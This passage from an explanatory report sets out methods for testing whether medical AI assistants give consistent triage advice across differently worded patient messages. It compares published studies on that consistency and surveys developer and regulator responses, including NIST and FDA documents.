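Before collecting any answers, the tester should publish the main comparison, the coding instructions, the passing thresholds, and the rules for excluding replies. Exclusions can hide the instability under study. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, for example, excluded the least stable verdicts, those where a model's three runs on the original post all disagreed. This affected few cases, but a stricter rule could lower the flip rate considerably.

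Naming one main comparison also reduces the number of cases needed. If all five comparisons with the neutral message were main comparisons and split the 5% significance level, the test would need about 932 cases. The other four can be secondary, with a correction for multiple comparisons. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, provides these corrections, power calculations, and standard errors that account for related cases.

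The main results fit in one table. These figures are invented:

| Version | Acceptable advice | Excess disagreement | Net shift towards less urgent advice | Right both before and after the fact changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched neutral message | 90% | Baseline | Baseline | 78% |
| Clinical summary | 91% | 1% | 0 points | 80% |
| Worried voice | 89% | 2% | −1 | 76% |
| Playing it down | 84% | 4% | 5 | 66% |
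| Dialect | 87% | 2% | 2 | 72% |
| Changed order | 88% | 1% | 1 | 75% |

Here the message that plays down the symptoms gets the worst advice. The tester can estimate how much of its gap is due to chance by randomly swapping the voice labels within each case, as *Same Illness, Different Voice* did. With 1,000 cases and two marked voices, chance alone produced a gap of more than 2.7 points only 5% of the time.

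The report should also give confidence intervals, separate results for each level of urgency, the exact model version and the test dates. Readers also need to see some of the replies. The tester can print every emergency case that received less urgent advice and a random sample of other changes, since hand-picked examples tend to be the most striking.

If a developer then tries to fix a problem, the new results should count the answers that got worse as well as those that improved. In *Same Illness, Different Voice*, having the model rewrite the patient's account before answering corrected 56.8% of the answers that had been wrong only in a marked voice, but it also made 19.8% of the previously correct answers to marked voices wrong.

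### How much change is tolerable?

Clinicians should set a separate limit for each kind of error, based on how much harm it could do, because a single limit on the flip rate would treat an unnecessary appointment like a missed heart attack. Suppose they accept unneeded GP visits in 5% of cases and judge that telling an emergency patient to stay at home is 50 times as harmful. For the same expected harm, they could accept the more dangerous error in only 0.1% of cases.

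A limit that low is very hard to verify. If a test finds no failures in n independent cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. The 100 clear emergencies in this protocol could expose a dangerous assistant, but even a run without failures would show only that the rate is below about 3%, which may not be low enough for clinicians. Showing that it is below 1% would take about 300 emergencies without a failure, and 0.1% would take about 3,000.

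The test should also limit the difference between tellings, for example to a net shift of no more than 5 points. It should set a minimum accuracy for every telling as well, or a developer could meet the limit by making the assistant worse on the tellings it handles best. Comparing the assistant with doctors on the same cases shows whether a limit is realistic, but not whether the remaining harm is acceptable.

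### How published tests compare

None of the main published tests has all the controls in this protocol:

| Test | Same telling repeated | Additions checked | Free-form answers | Changed-fact controls | Newest models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gourabathina and colleagues, typos and tone | At least three runs | Length and sentiment only | Yes | No | GPT-4 |
| *The MedPerturb Dataset* | Three runs | Indirectly | No | No | GPT-4 |
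| *Same Illness, Different Voice* | No | Yes | No | No | Small open models |
| *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* | No | Fixed template | No | No | ChatGPT Health, January 2026 |
| Fraile Navarro and colleagues, wording and format | Two runs | Yes, by a physician | Yes | No | GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 |
| van Nuenen and Sachdeva | Three runs, original posts only | Sample of 100 | In one part | No | GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
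| Tonneau and colleagues | Three runs, but one for GPT-5.2 in the main test | Dialect text only | No | No | GPT-5.2 |
| Feng and colleagues, order of facts | No | Same facts reordered | No | Partly, with misleading clues | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Kimi K2.6 |

Studies lack changed-fact controls more often than any other part of the full protocol. Fraile Navarro and colleagues' design comes closest to that protocol and would be the easiest to extend. Xia's hospital study included GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon, but it compared their recommendations only by the words they shared.

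### What do developers and regulators do?

*POSIX* (2024), which proposes a measure of sensitivity to wording, noted that developers' announcements of the most widely used models often included no analysis of this sensitivity. Developers have since published studies of their health assistants, but Google's trials with real users did not test whether the advice was consistent.

According to Pulse, OpenAI responded to the ChatGPT Health test by saying that it continuously updates and refines the model. That is a fair reason to repeat a consistency test after each update rather than apply old results to the current product.

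Official guidance so far concerns how to run evaluations in general. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the US standards agency NIST invited comments on its draft guidance until March 2026. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), in which researchers submitted their findings on the reliability of AI agents, describes the draft's practices as voluntary. A companion NIST publication covers statistical models for measuring uncertainty in test results, using data from 22 language models.

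The International Network's guidance mainly covers tests of what models can do. It leaves out tests of how likely a model is to respond in a certain way, which arguably include tests of consistent advice. It also notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to be reproducible and to have internal and external validity, meaning roughly that the results are sound and apply outside the test. A developer could meet those conditions without testing the same case told in different ways.

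In August 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. According to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, the agency thinks the range of possible inputs may be too large for the usual testing on a representative sample. A consistency test partly addresses this problem, because it checks a limited set of deliberately chosen changes to each case.

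Katten's *FDA seeks public feedback on regulatory approach for generative AI* explains that the paper also raises the question of monitoring devices after release, including for changes in the underlying model. The paper imposes no requirements and only invites comments, which were due by 19 October 2026. MedTech Dive reports that no medical device on the market yet uses generative AI in a regulated way.
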